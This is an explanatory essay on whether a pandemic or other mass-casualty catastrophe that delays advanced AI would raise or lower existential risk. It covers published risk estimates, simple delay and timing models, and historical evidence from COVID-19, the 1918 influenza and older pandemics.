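# Whether catastrophes that kill many people change existential risk, and how survival-conditioned reasoning handles them

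## The question and the ideas it depends on

Existential risk is the probability, over a stated period, that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of what its future could have held. Many people who study it consider advanced AI its largest single source, which raises an awkward question about other disasters. If a pandemic killed a tenth of humanity, and the deaths and disruption delayed advanced AI by five years, would extinction become more or less likely?

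Both numbers are illustrative. A tenth of the present population is a little over 800 million people. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, gives estimated death tolls of 3–5% of the world's population for the 1918 influenza pandemic, 2–4% for the Second World War and 17–45% for the Black Death. The imagined pandemic would therefore kill a larger share of the world's population than any catastrophe since industrialisation, and there is no close precedent for how laboratories, governments or supply chains would respond.

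The case for "less likely" is that if AI is dangerous mainly because people are building it faster than they are learning to control it, five more years of learning could help. But every other danger would persist through those five years, and the survivors would build AI in a poorer, more frightened and perhaps more hostile world. Both effects could be real, so much of the dispute is about how large each one is.

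### Terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The second part covers cases where people survive but, for example, a totalitarian government uses AI to hold power permanently. The philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects a simpler definition, human extinction alone, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. One problem is that humans will eventually go extinct whatever anyone does, so formal definitions usually refer to *premature* extinction.

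A mass-casualty catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors who could recover. Examples include the Black Death and the imagined pandemic. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three cases, which The New York Review of Books recounts: world peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He guessed that most people would see a larger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far larger, because killing the last 1% would also prevent every later generation from existing.

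Mass-casualty catastrophes also seem much more likely than extinction. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013), Brian Tomasik, who writes on reducing suffering, reproduces the median answers from a 2008 survey of conference participants. For the worst engineered pandemic, the medians were a 10% chance of more than a billion deaths and a 2% chance of extinction. For natural pandemics, they were 5% and 0.05%, a ratio of 100 to 1.

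Even if humanity could recover from a catastrophe, however, it might not. Open Philanthropy points out that the usual definition of existential risk leaves open whether an event that kills hundreds of millions counts as one. For example, such an event might stall science for decades, and another disaster might strike in that time. The mass-casualty event would then have been the first step of an existential catastrophe.

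Three more terms concern how risk adds up over time. Background risk is the yearly chance of existential catastrophe from causes other than advanced AI: an asteroid impact, a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic. State risk builds up for as long as humanity stays in a dangerous condition. Living with large nuclear arsenals is the standard example, and *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* makes the point that even a very low yearly chance of such a war, if it never falls, becomes near certainty over enough years. The formula is simple. If the yearly chance is *r* and stays constant, the chance of at least one such event in *n* years is

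1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

With an illustrative *r* of 0.1%, that gives about 0.5% over five years, 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years.

Transition risk is different in kind because humanity faces it once, while going through a change. The most important example here is building superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. That particular danger ends if the AI turns out to be safe. Delaying the transition reduces the risk only to the extent that people use the time to prepare.

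The categories overlap because background risk is defined by the cause of a danger, while the other two terms describe how risk accumulates. Most background risk is state risk, but AI can create state risk too, for example if rival countries spend decades in a standoff with AI-controlled weapons. In the case of the imagined pandemic, a five-year delay certainly adds five years of state risk, and it offsets that risk only if the transition itself becomes safer.

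### Estimates of the risks

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known estimates in his book *The Precipice* (2020). They cover the probability of existential catastrophe over the following hundred years, and Ord asked readers to rely only on their order of magnitude. A later set comes from *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post whose author describes the numbers as poorly thought out and only weakly endorsed.

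| Cause | Ord (2020), next 100 years | Later set, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | about 10% | 50% |
| Engineered pandemics | about 3% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | about 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Climate change | about 0.1% | 0.1% |
| All causes | about 1 in 6 | no total given |

Most of the rest of Ord's total comes from other human-made dangers, including ones nobody has foreseen yet. The later author also includes unknown risks, at 3%.

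These numbers are why the question about delay is worth asking. On Ord's figures, an event that cut AI risk by a tenth would remove one percentage point of existential risk, ten times his estimate for nuclear war. On the later figures it would remove five points. But the size of the benefit depends heavily on whose estimate one starts from. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part in a 2022 contest, some of them subject experts and others "superforecasters", people with proven records on shorter-range questions. The experts put extinction from AI at about 3% by 2100, and the superforecasters thought extinction in general was roughly a tenth as likely as the experts did. If that ratio holds for AI, cutting the superforecasters' figure by a tenth would remove only a few hundredths of a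 percentage point, which a modest increase in any other danger could cancel. The two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their track record doesn't settle who is right.

Forecasters in the same tournament estimated the chance of a disaster on the scale of the imagined pandemic, defined as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The superforecasters' median estimate by 2100 was about 9% for all causes together, 4% for nuclear war, and 1.8% for biological causes.

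*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026) reports a newer figure, but only for the total. The 59 respondents, all attending a meeting on existential risk, gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Most people who attend such a meeting already believe the danger is large, so the median is weak evidence of wider expert opinion.

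Some of the spread comes from differing definitions. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that people who quote a "p(doom)", insiders' shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, may mean literal extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. The introduction to 80,000 Hours' interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* presents Ord's total of 1 in 6 as humanity's chance of "being extinguished", although it also includes futures in which people survive but their prospects are ruined.

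A commenter on another forum post, *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, thinks Ord's estimate of extinction by nuclear war is too high, but argues that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect, because a war could make other fatal dangers worse or help a permanently awful regime into power. If that is right, treating the 0.1% figure as nuclear war's whole contribution to existential risk leaves out the larger part. The same problem arises with the imagined pandemic, where nearly all the effects at issue are indirect.

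### Three questions that people confuse

Whether the pandemic raises or lowers existential risk is a question about probabilities, so people with opposite moral views could agree on the answer. Someone could give either answer and still consider the pandemic horrific.

Whether the pandemic would be good depends on all its effects, including more than 800 million deaths. A fall in existential risk would be one of those effects, and its weight depends on whom one counts. The pandemic leaves 90% of people alive to face whatever risk remains. If one counts only people now alive, takes Ord's 1 in 6 as the starting risk, and assumes that every existential catastrophe kills everyone, the risk would have to fall from about 17% to about 7% for the expected number of survivors to be the same as without the pandemic, since 0.9 × 0.926 is about 0.833. No one has argued that a five-year delay would reduce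 the risk by nearly that much. Someone who also counts all future generations needs a much smaller fall, because extinction would also prevent all those future lives.

People who agree on the probabilities can still reach opposite judgements if their values differ. Tomasik's main concern is suffering, and in a 2015 note he withdrew his support for efforts to reduce existential risks other than AI because he thought a surviving civilisation might spread suffering into space. He did not claim that those risks were smaller than others thought.

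Whether anyone should act on the answer, by causing a disaster or by doing something less drastic, such as cutting the budget for preventing one, is a separate question. It involves considerations that a risk estimate does not contain: the prohibition on killing, the chance that the estimate has the wrong sign, and how everyone else would react. Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that even if catastrophes turned out to improve the long-run future, people should never support them, because so many others care deeply about preventing them and there are ways to improve the future without disregarding that concern.

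### Who has raised the matter

An early discussion took place in 2011 on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, in the comments on a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011), a research group concerned with safe AI. One commenter thought nuclear war very unlikely to cause immediate extinction, but feared that it could cripple civilisation beyond recovery and that an unstable society would take fewer precautions with dangerous technology. This commenter guessed that the possibility of nuclear war took between 0.1% and 1% off the chance of a "positive singularity", a future in which machines become more intelligent than people and the outcome is good for people. Someone replied, unhappily, that nuclear war or another non-existential catastrophe would probably reduce existential risk overall, because people would have more time to think about the dangers while they rebuilt.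 The same person added that trying to cause a war for this reason was probably "not a winning strategy".

A third commenter treated the guess of 0.1% to 1% as the product of three probabilities: that a nuclear war happens, that such a war spoils a future that would otherwise have gone well, and that the future would go well without a war. If the chance of war is 1/5 and the chance of a good future is 1/4, the chance that a war spoils that future is between 2% and 20%. The commenter found that range plausible but warned that the number has to be harm minus benefit, and might well be negative.

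The commenter who made the guess replied that if a war is twice as likely to increase existential risk as to decrease it by the same amount, the expected harm is 2/3 − 1/3, or one third of what it would be with no chance of benefit. The value of preventing war would then shrink but keep roughly the same order of magnitude. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the two-to-one odds, which the commenter supposed without giving evidence.

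Others in the thread disputed that extra time would help. One argued that survivors might struggle to rebuild an advanced society after their predecessors had used up the easily reached coal and oil. The person who made the original guess doubted that thinking about future technology achieves much before there is a credible research programme to think about. This second objection is weaker now than in 2011 because researchers have powerful AI systems to study, but it would apply again if a catastrophe destroyed those systems or scattered the researchers.

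In 2013, Tomasik gave more weight to conflict than to the extra time for reflection a catastrophe might allow, because catastrophes make war more likely and war could set countries racing to build AI. He thought it very unclear whether the extra time would help or harm, since slower progress would also mean slower growth in wisdom and prosperity. In June of that year, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of AI, considered slower economic growth without a catastrophe. *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (Yudkowsky, 2013) suggested that slower growth might be good news for "friendly AI", meaning AI with goals that are safe for humanity, because it would leave more time for work that depends on long chains of insight. A reader replied that the cause of the slowdown matters, since a cold war could slow the economy while speeding up military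 research.

More recently, the philosopher William MacAskill has said he is unsure whether catastrophes short of extinction raise or lower the chance of a later existential catastrophe. He has modelled what happens if civilisation collapses and must develop AI a second time.

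## How a delay to AI changes the total risk

One equation combines the ways in which a mass-casualty catastrophe could change existential risk:

R = *e* + (1 − *e*)[*H* + (1 − *H*)·*a*·*m*].

*R* is the total existential risk, and *e* is the chance that the event itself causes extinction. *H* is the background risk during the delay, *a* is the AI risk that remains after the delay, and *m* is a multiplier on *a* for changed conditions, with 1 meaning no change. Humanity has to survive the event, then the delay, then the arrival of AI, and each risk applies only if humanity survived the earlier ones. The total risk is therefore 1 minus the product of the three chances of survival: *R* = 1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *a*·*m*). Background risk is counted from the date when AI would have arrived without the event, because the simple version assumes that the background risk before then is the same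 either way.

The delay adds the full background risk *H* only if safe, superintelligent AI would have removed the other dangers. If the AI would have left them as they were, humanity would have faced the same background risk in those years anyway, and the delay adds none. If it would have removed half of the danger, the delay adds only half of *H*.

### The imagined pandemic in numbers

Suppose that AI risk without the pandemic is 20%, which lies between Ord's 10% and the 50% in the later set of estimates. The pandemic delays AI by five years, safety work removes 0.4 percentage points of AI risk a year, and background risk is 0.1% a year. All these numbers are illustrative. After five years *a* is 18% and *H* is about 0.5%. If *e* is 0 and *m* is 1, then

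R = 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.18 ≈ 18.4%.

The delay lowers AI risk by 2 points but total risk by only 1.6, because background risk adds 0.4. Background risk adds slightly less than its full 0.5 points because in 18% of futures AI would have caused a catastrophe anyway.

This calculation assumes that the pandemic's only effect is to delay AI, though any real pandemic would have other effects. Later sections test *e*, *m* and the five-year figure.

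### When waiting stops paying

Consider one more year of delay. If AI arrives now, humanity comes through with probability 1 − *a*. If it arrives a year later, humanity must first survive a year of background risk *b* and then face a lower AI risk, *a*′. Waiting is better if

(1 − *b*)(1 − *a*′) > 1 − *a*, which simplifies to *a* − *a*′ > *b*(1 − *a*′).

So delay reduces total risk if AI risk falls each year by more than roughly the yearly background risk. The exact threshold is slightly lower, at about 0.08 percentage points a year in the running example, and the assumed fall of 0.4 points is five times that. The five-year delay would stop helping if background risk rose from 0.1% to about 0.5% a year.

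Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) summarises a minimal model, published by Binder in 2021, that gives a version of this rule. In that model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

How long a delay keeps reducing total risk depends on how AI risk falls over time. The table continues the running example under two assumptions. In the first, AI risk falls by 0.4 percentage points a year until it reaches zero. In the second, it falls each year by 2% of whatever risk remains, which is also 0.4 points in the first year.

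| Length of delay | Total risk if AI risk falls 0.4 points a year | Total risk if AI risk falls by 2% of itself a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 5 years | 18.4% | 18.5% |
| 25 years | 12.2% | 14.2% |
| 50 years | 4.9% | 11.8% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 11.9% |

The choice makes little difference over five years but a large one over fifty. With proportional progress, the total risk is lowest, at about 11%, after roughly 70 years, when AI risk has fallen to just under 5%. After that, although AI is still far from safe, each further year of waiting adds more risk than it removes.

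Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has given rough figures for this stopping point in forum discussions. For someone who cares mainly about the long-run future, he thought that further delay stops being worthwhile when another year would reduce the risk by between 0.01 and 0.1 percentage points. He warned that the total risk would probably still be notably higher than 0.1% then, perhaps more than ten times as high. He later settled on about 0.1 percentage points a year, or 0.002 if one ignores outside shocks and counts only the people who die of ordinary causes during the delay.

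The gap between those last two figures shows that most of what Greenblatt counts against waiting is the chance that a war, a pandemic or some other shock leaves people building AI under worse governance. He guessed that the chance of such a shock is about 1% a year. He was imagining a world in which governments already take AI risk seriously, so there was good governance to lose. Still, these shocks include events like the imagined pandemic, which the argument for delay counts as a possible benefit. The disagreement is about *m* in the equation.

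### What a year of safety work is worth

The rule needs an estimate of how fast AI risk falls, which is the least reliable number in the calculation. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that, in some realistic scenarios, AI will kill or disempower the entire human species unless people restrain its development to give alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) more time. Someone can accept that argument without knowing whether a year of delay reduces the risk by a tenth of a percentage point or by ten percentage points.

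*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) is the most direct attempt to estimate the numbers. McAleese asked how likely a superintelligent AI created in 2022 would be to cause an existential catastrophe. Ord's 10% estimate was too low for this purpose because it accounts for the safety work Ord expected people to do before AI arrived. With no safety work at all, McAleese thought the risk might be 90% or higher. The paper uses 50%, falling by about one percentage point a year, which amounts to a guess that alignment takes fifty years to solve.

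McAleese calculated the risk added by waiting from Ord's estimates for nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics and other natural disasters. These total about 0.3% a century, or 0.003% a year. On these figures, a year of delay removes roughly 300 times as much risk as it adds, and a thousand years of waiting would add only about 3%.

New technologies other than AI make the comparison closer. McAleese combined Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and for other human-made dangers, including unforeseen ones, into a risk of about 8% over the century. These are mostly transition risks, and safe AI might help humanity survive them. If AI comes late, humanity may have to survive several such transitions without its help and then face the risk from AI. McAleese concluded that speeding up AI might lower the total risk if the combined risk from these other dangers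 is larger than AI risk or is growing.

However, the break-even rule compares yearly rates, so comparing totals for the century can mislead. A risk of 8% spread evenly over a hundred years is about 0.08 points a year, less than a tenth of the one point a year that McAleese credits to alignment research. For hurrying to lower the total risk, the danger from other technologies would have to be concentrated in a few years, or alignment research would have to slow to a small fraction of the assumed pace. The 0.08 points and the 0.003 points for state risks add up to nearly the 0.1% a year in the running example, so that number is at least in line with Ord's.

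A pandemic might also slow the other dangerous technologies. If it delayed synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms, by as many years as AI, engineered viruses would not arrive any earlier relative to AI, and part of *H* would disappear. McAleese makes a similar point about a deliberate policy of slowing every risky technology together.

There is little evidence that the risk would fall by one percentage point a year. McAleese supposed that progress would slow as researchers solved the easy problems first, but that their numbers would grow and their work would become more relevant as existing systems came to resemble the eventual superintelligence. If these trends cancel out, progress is steady. No one has measured whether they do, and reducing the risk from 2% to 1% would probably take longer than reducing it from 50% to 49%. The steady rate also depends on the number of researchers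 continuing to grow, and a catastrophe might well interrupt that growth.

### Whether safety work needs calendar time

If safe AI depends on long chains of insight, as Yudkowsky argued in 2013, then safety work is short of time rather than money or staff. He thought people could build unsafe AI, by contrast, from many pieces developed in parallel. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a response from the same month, concludes that safety work falls behind in a faster economy because it gains less from extra workers.

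A slowdown can help safety even when AI development and safety research lose the same share of their people. Suppose building unsafe AI takes 1,000 researcher-years of work, which can be split among any number of people. Making AI safe takes ten insights, each of which needs a year and depends on the one before. With 100 people on each side, both finish in ten years. If a richer world has 200 people on each side, unsafe AI arrives in five years, but the safety work still takes ten. If a disaster leaves only 90 on each side, unsafe AI takes about eleven years, and the safety work finishes about a year earlier.

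Yudkowsky thought that unsafe AI would also benefit more from raw computing power than safe AI would. He anticipated the reply that growth pays for more safety research, and answered that it also pays for more AI research in general, which can make better use of the money. He asked whether a well-meaning person should avoid opportunities to speed up growth. He was not proposing that anyone slow the economy. He expected such efforts to have very small effects and considered many of them risky.

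Most of the readers who replied disputed the link between growth and AI. One pointed out that research is such a small part of the world economy that almost any other influence could outweigh the effect of growth on it, and Yudkowsky agreed. Another thought that high growth with total peace would be much safer than low growth with war, because companies are more likely than a nation at war to be satisfied with AI that serves only as a tool. A third argued that growth sums up nearly everything people do, so the question has no answer until someone specifies what caused the slowdown. That objection is hard to answer. Here the cause is the pandemic, which would change much more than the growth rate.

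The premise about insights also seems weaker than it did in 2013. Much current safety research consists of experiments on existing AI systems, and this work can make use of more people and computing power. Extra calendar time alone helps less the more safety depends on such experiments.

If researchers need the systems themselves to make progress on safety, the timing of the extra years also matters. Bostrom expects moderate progress until someone builds AI that matches people in every area, because researchers can study only its precursors. Once such a system exists but before it is widely deployed, they can test it and use it to help with the research. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a gradual slowdown. He therefore often favours moving quickly to that point and pausing there. Greenblatt also wants the pause to come late,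 when AI systems can do all the relevant safety work themselves, and guesses that two years at that point would cut the risk of AI seizing power by a half or perhaps a third.

Because nobody chooses when a pandemic strikes, the delay it causes could easily come years before a delay would be most useful. Five years of delay that early might be worth less than one well-timed year.

### The case for going faster

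Two economists, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, have made the most careful argument that slower progress raises risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a world in which the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. Write *A* for the level of technology, δ(*A*) for the yearly risk at that level, and *v*(*A*) for the speed at which technology is advancing when it gets there. The cumulative risk is then

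X = ∫ δ(*A*)/*v*(*A*) d*A*,

and the chance that humanity never suffers such a catastrophe is exp(−X). Speed is in the denominator. If progress through some dangerous stretch of technology happens twice as fast, humanity spends half as long there and runs half the cumulative risk.

The effect of changing speed depends on whether the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero. If it doesn't, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed, unless a permanent speed-up is large enough to make X finite. If it does, going faster brings the safe period closer. Slowing down doesn't help in either case. A speed-up can make the next few years more dangerous and still lower the risk over the whole future, so people living through it might misjudge its effect.

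To explain why risk would fall, the paper adds a government to its model that can give up some consumption in return for safety. A poor society spends little on safety because it has more urgent uses for its money. As it grows richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so it spends more on safety. If the value of extra consumption declines fast enough, yearly risk rises for a time and then falls. In the paper's simulation, the yearly risk is 0.1% today and peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

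In the same model, if technology stood still at today's level for five years and then resumed its course, humanity would face an extra 0.5% risk, and the chance of survival would fall by about 0.3 percentage points. That 0.5% is the same as *H* in the running example. The simulation leaves out the reduction in AI risk from giving safety researchers five more years.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how much that omission could matter. In one of their examples, safety improves over time, regardless of technology. Speeding up technology enough then lowers the chance of survival from above zero to zero, because the dangers grow faster than the protections. So the dispute depends largely on whether safety comes with wealth and technology or with time. If it comes with technology, a delay postpones safety as well as danger.

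Transition risk weakens Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion further, as they acknowledge. If each new technology carries a fixed chance of disaster regardless of how fast it is developed, speed doesn't change the total risk, and only stopping before the dangerous technology helps. Speed raises the total if developing several technologies at once makes each one more dangerous, and lowers it if developing them together makes each one less dangerous. A good policy response can make faster development the safer option again, but they say that their equations exaggerate one reason for this, because the model lets a single safety effort protect against many dangers at once. This part of the paper is the most relevant to delaying superintelligent AI, and its answer is the least definite.

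The results about speed also assume a balanced change, in which all technologies that affect risk speed up or slow down together. A pandemic might instead slow chip factories while speeding up vaccine research. The policy results assume that governments choose well, but the paper cites Shulman and Thornley, who argue that real spending on existential risk is far from optimal. The basic argument also assumes that technology passes each level only once, but after a severe enough disaster it would pass some levels again. The paper's extreme case is a shock that returns the world to 1924, after which the nuclear standoffs happen again.

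Results in this area can also depend on how they are computed. The post *‘The AI Dilemma’* extends a growth model by the economist Chad Jones to include the option of pausing AI deployment to work on safety. According to a correction in August 2025, the original code had searched for the best pause only locally. With the corrected code, the best pause was longer than zero for some settings.

### If only people now alive count

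So far, the aim has been to minimise the chance of an existential catastrophe. In his paper, Bostrom instead considers when superintelligent AI should arrive if the only aim is to give people now alive the longest and best lives. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because everyone now alive is going to die and superintelligent AI might cure ageing.

His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have on average about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when *x* is below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If AI added only 20 years to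 the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Even when waiting makes AI safer, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends short delays for most moderate risks. If the risk starts at 20%, it is best to launch at once when the risk falls by 1% of its current level each year, and to wait about eight months when it falls by 10% of that level. In the running example, the risk also starts at 20% and falls by about 2% of its current level each year. The best delay in Bostrom's model is then zero, whereas a delay of about 70 years would minimise existential risk.

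The two answers differ because they weigh a year's delay against different risks. For existential risk, it is the yearly chance that humanity perishes, 0.1%. In Bostrom's model, it is the yearly chance that a person dies, 1 in 40, or 2.5%. With an AI risk of 20%, his equations imply that a year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces that risk by about 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.08 points for existential risk.

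That figure probably overstates the harm of a short delay. A constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan, but it implies far more deaths in the next few years than will occur. Bostrom puts current deaths at 170,000 a day, which is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of the world's population. At that rate, the threshold falls to roughly half a point a year. The running example, at 0.4 points, is still slightly below it. Without a delay, 80% of the people now alive would live to see AI arrive safely, compared with about 79% with a five-year delay, before subtracting those killed by the pandemic.

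Greenblatt reached a similar threshold in a different way. Counting only present people, he treated a year of delay as equivalent to 0.5% of them dying, and an AI takeover as roughly equivalent to three fifths of them dying. He put the risk of takeover at 30%, so a year's delay is worth it if it cuts that risk by about 0.75 percentage points, or a fortieth.

Readers of Bostrom's paper objected to its starting point. One said that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. Another said that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, as well as long and healthy lives for themselves. Bostrom replied that he does not hold the view as a whole, but examines it because it may be part of a more plausible view. He added that people also want their parents to live, which favours an earlier launch, and he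 left the timing that would minimise existential risk for possible future work.

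## Whether a mass-casualty event would slow AI, and by how much

The running example assumes a five-year delay, and a shorter delay would reduce the benefit roughly in proportion. No close precedent exists, so the evidence comes from much milder or much older pandemics, wartime research, and economic models that link new ideas to the number of people looking for them.

### What AI progress depends on

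Developers of advanced AI need researchers, chips, electricity and money, and they increasingly rely on AI systems that do research. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) breaks down the cost of leading models such as GPT-4. Chips and staff were the largest items, at tens of millions of dollars each. Other server parts made up 15–22% of the cost, the connections between machines 9–13%, and energy 2–6%. Electricity is essential despite its small share of the cost, because a data centre can't train models without it.

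Deaths would permanently reduce the number of researchers, while lockdowns would mostly send them home, where they could still run experiments remotely. A company that lost a tenth of its researchers at random could move the survivors to its most important projects, and might slow down by less than a tenth. It could slow down by more than that if the dead included the only people who knew how to do something, or if illness and bereavement kept many survivors from working.

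A breakdown in trade would do the most harm to the supply of chips. Making an advanced chip takes machines and materials from many countries, and factory staff can't work from home. The chips already in data centres would keep working for several years, so a few months without new chips would mainly postpone new data centres. If production stopped for several years, the stock of working chips would start to shrink.

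Power stations need operators, spare parts and fuel. Governments would probably protect the grid ahead of most other industries, but in a shortage they might cut off data centres before hospitals and homes.

Funding may be the most fragile input to AI development. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that the computing power used to train AI models has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more. If investors lost confidence after a catastrophe, that growth could stop even if every researcher and chip survived.

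### COVID-19

COVID-19 is the only large pandemic of the modern AI era. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) puts its death toll at more than 7 million people worldwide, about 0.1% of humanity, and the loss of output at nearly 4% of GDP in the United States and many other economies.

Training compute shows no obvious slowdown from the COVID-19 pandemic. OpenAI released GPT-3, then the largest model, in late May 2020, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations. At fourfold growth a year from then, the largest model would have used 1 × 10^25 operations by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 4 × 10^25 by December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra. Epoch's estimates for those two models are slightly higher, at 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. If the pandemic had set developers back a full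 year, the models would have used about a quarter of the predicted compute.

Epoch estimates that compute growth in the largest models slowed around 2018, with an 80% interval that ends in August 2019, before the pandemic. For language models alone, it dates a slowdown to mid-2020, with an interval that includes the pandemic. Epoch attributes this slowdown to language models having started small, grown unusually fast, and then caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. That seems plausible, because their compute then grew about fivefold a year, close to the rate for leading models in general. Still, there are too few very large models to reveal a delay of a few months, and nobody knows how fast compute would have grown without COVID-19.

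Investment in training also seems to have held up. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimates that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, a period that includes the pandemic. Carmakers and electronics firms ran short of chips in 2020 and 2021, but AI developers evidently found enough. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, growth since 2018 has probably come mainly from using more hardware in each training cluster. AI was a small customer of the chip industry during the pandemic but is now one of the largest, so a similar shortage would be harder to avoid.

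COVID-19 is therefore good evidence that AI development can continue through lockdowns, remote work and a short recession, but poor evidence about the effects of mass death. It killed a small share of the population and a smaller share of researchers, because its victims were mainly older people. The imagined pandemic would kill about a hundred times as many people, and AI companies could not count on the rest of the economy to keep working.

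### The 1918 influenza

The influenza of 1918–1920 was deadlier and killed many healthy young adults. Barro, Ursúa and Weng (2020), in *The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic*, estimate that it killed 40 million people, or 2.1% of humanity. To separate its economic effects from those of the First World War, they compared annual growth in up to 42 countries with each country's deaths from influenza and from combat. Each percentage point of the population that died of influenza was associated with a fall of about 3% in GDP per person. For a typical country, this implies a fall of about 6% in GDP and 8% in consumption.

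Policy Research in Macroeconomics, a group of economists, disputes the estimate, arguing that GDP records for Europe and North America do not show a decline of that size. Even if the estimate is right, it is weak evidence about the imagined pandemic. Scaling it up to a death rate of 10% gives a 30% fall in GDP per person, but no country in the data lost more than 5.8% of its people.

The death rate also varied widely between countries. The United States lost 0.5% of its population, China about 1.4% and India 5.2%, and countries that were richer in 1913 tended to have lower death rates. If a pandemic killed 10% of humanity in the same pattern, it would kill about 2.4% of Americans. Most AI development takes place in the United States and China, so it might suffer less than the global toll suggests, though an engineered disease might not follow that pattern.

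GDP is only a rough guide to research. *Lockdowns and Innovation* (Berkes, Deschênes and colleagues, 2020) measured invention directly by counting monthly patent applications from 1910 to 1926 in 50 large US cities. It compared cities where school closures, bans on gatherings and quarantines totalled more than 90 days with cities where they were shorter. Patenting did not differ significantly between the two groups during the pandemic, but afterwards it was 7–12% higher in the cities with long restrictions, relative to the others. Over the whole period, the gain was about 20% for inventions by teams and 6% for those by single inventors. The paper suggests that long restrictions reduced uncertainty and helped businesses survive. That would matter most for inventions that need an organisation behind them, and advanced AI is an extreme case.

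But all 50 cities had influenza, so the comparison measures the effect of longer restrictions, not of the deaths. Closing schools, the most common measure, does little to keep inventors apart, and people in cities with shorter restrictions may have stayed at home by choice. Berkes and colleagues also cite research on Prohibition that found patenting fell by 8–18% in counties where alcohol had been legal, apparently because people met and talked less.

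Patenting in the 50 cities had declined since early 1917, around the time the United States entered the war, but it rebounded sharply in October and November 1918, when influenza deaths peaked. The end of the war probably explains much of the rebound, but a disease that killed one American in 200 did not prevent it.

### Older pandemics and wars

The evidence on much larger death tolls is centuries old. *Longer-run Economic Consequences of Pandemics* (Jordà, Singh and Taylor, 2020) studied 19 pandemics since the 14th century, each of which killed at least 100,000 people. It compared European interest rates, and wages and output in Britain, with what earlier trends predicted. About 20 years after a pandemic, interest rates were roughly 1.5 percentage points lower than expected, and they took about 40 years to return to normal. Real wages in Britain were 8% higher after 20 years, and GDP per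 person in England was nearly 5% higher.

Their explanation is that a pandemic kills workers but leaves buildings, tools and land intact. Each survivor has more to work with, labour becomes scarce, and wages rise. After the Black Death, England's workforce fell by 25–40% and real wages roughly doubled. Wars had the opposite effect on interest rates because they also destroyed capital. If the same holds for AI, a nuclear war would delay it longer than a pandemic that killed as many people, because the war could also destroy data centres, factories and power stations.

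A pandemic could slow research even if it raised output per person, as in these results, because total output could still fall. If a tenth of the population dies and output per survivor rises by 5%, total output is 5.5% lower, and so are the resources available for research. The extra capital per person would not last, because equipment wears out, and AI chips age much faster than buildings or land.

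The study also cannot show how effects grow with the number of deaths, because past death tolls are so uncertain that Jordà and colleagues recorded only whether a pandemic had occurred. Most of the 19 pandemics killed a far smaller share of the population than the Black Death. The Black Death struck a farming economy whose villages could feed themselves without their neighbours, whereas an advanced chip factory cannot operate without its suppliers.

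Wartime research shows how a government can offset the damage. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, through which the US government paid for military research in the Second World War. Using data on every invention the agency funded, they found that its spending led to clusters of technology companies across the country. The effects on local invention and high-tech employment lasted until at least the 1970s.

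A government that saw AI as vital to recovery or defence could respond in the same way, and the catastrophe might then delay AI only briefly or even speed it up. But Gross and Sampat measured the effect of research money, not wartime deaths. The United States lost about 0.3% of its people in that war, and its factories and universities were almost untouched. A country that had just lost a tenth of its population might not be able to organise a similar effort.

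### Population and new ideas

Growth theory offers a way to estimate what the loss of people alone would do. In the models that Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, examines, people discover ideas, so fewer people means fewer discoveries. One version is

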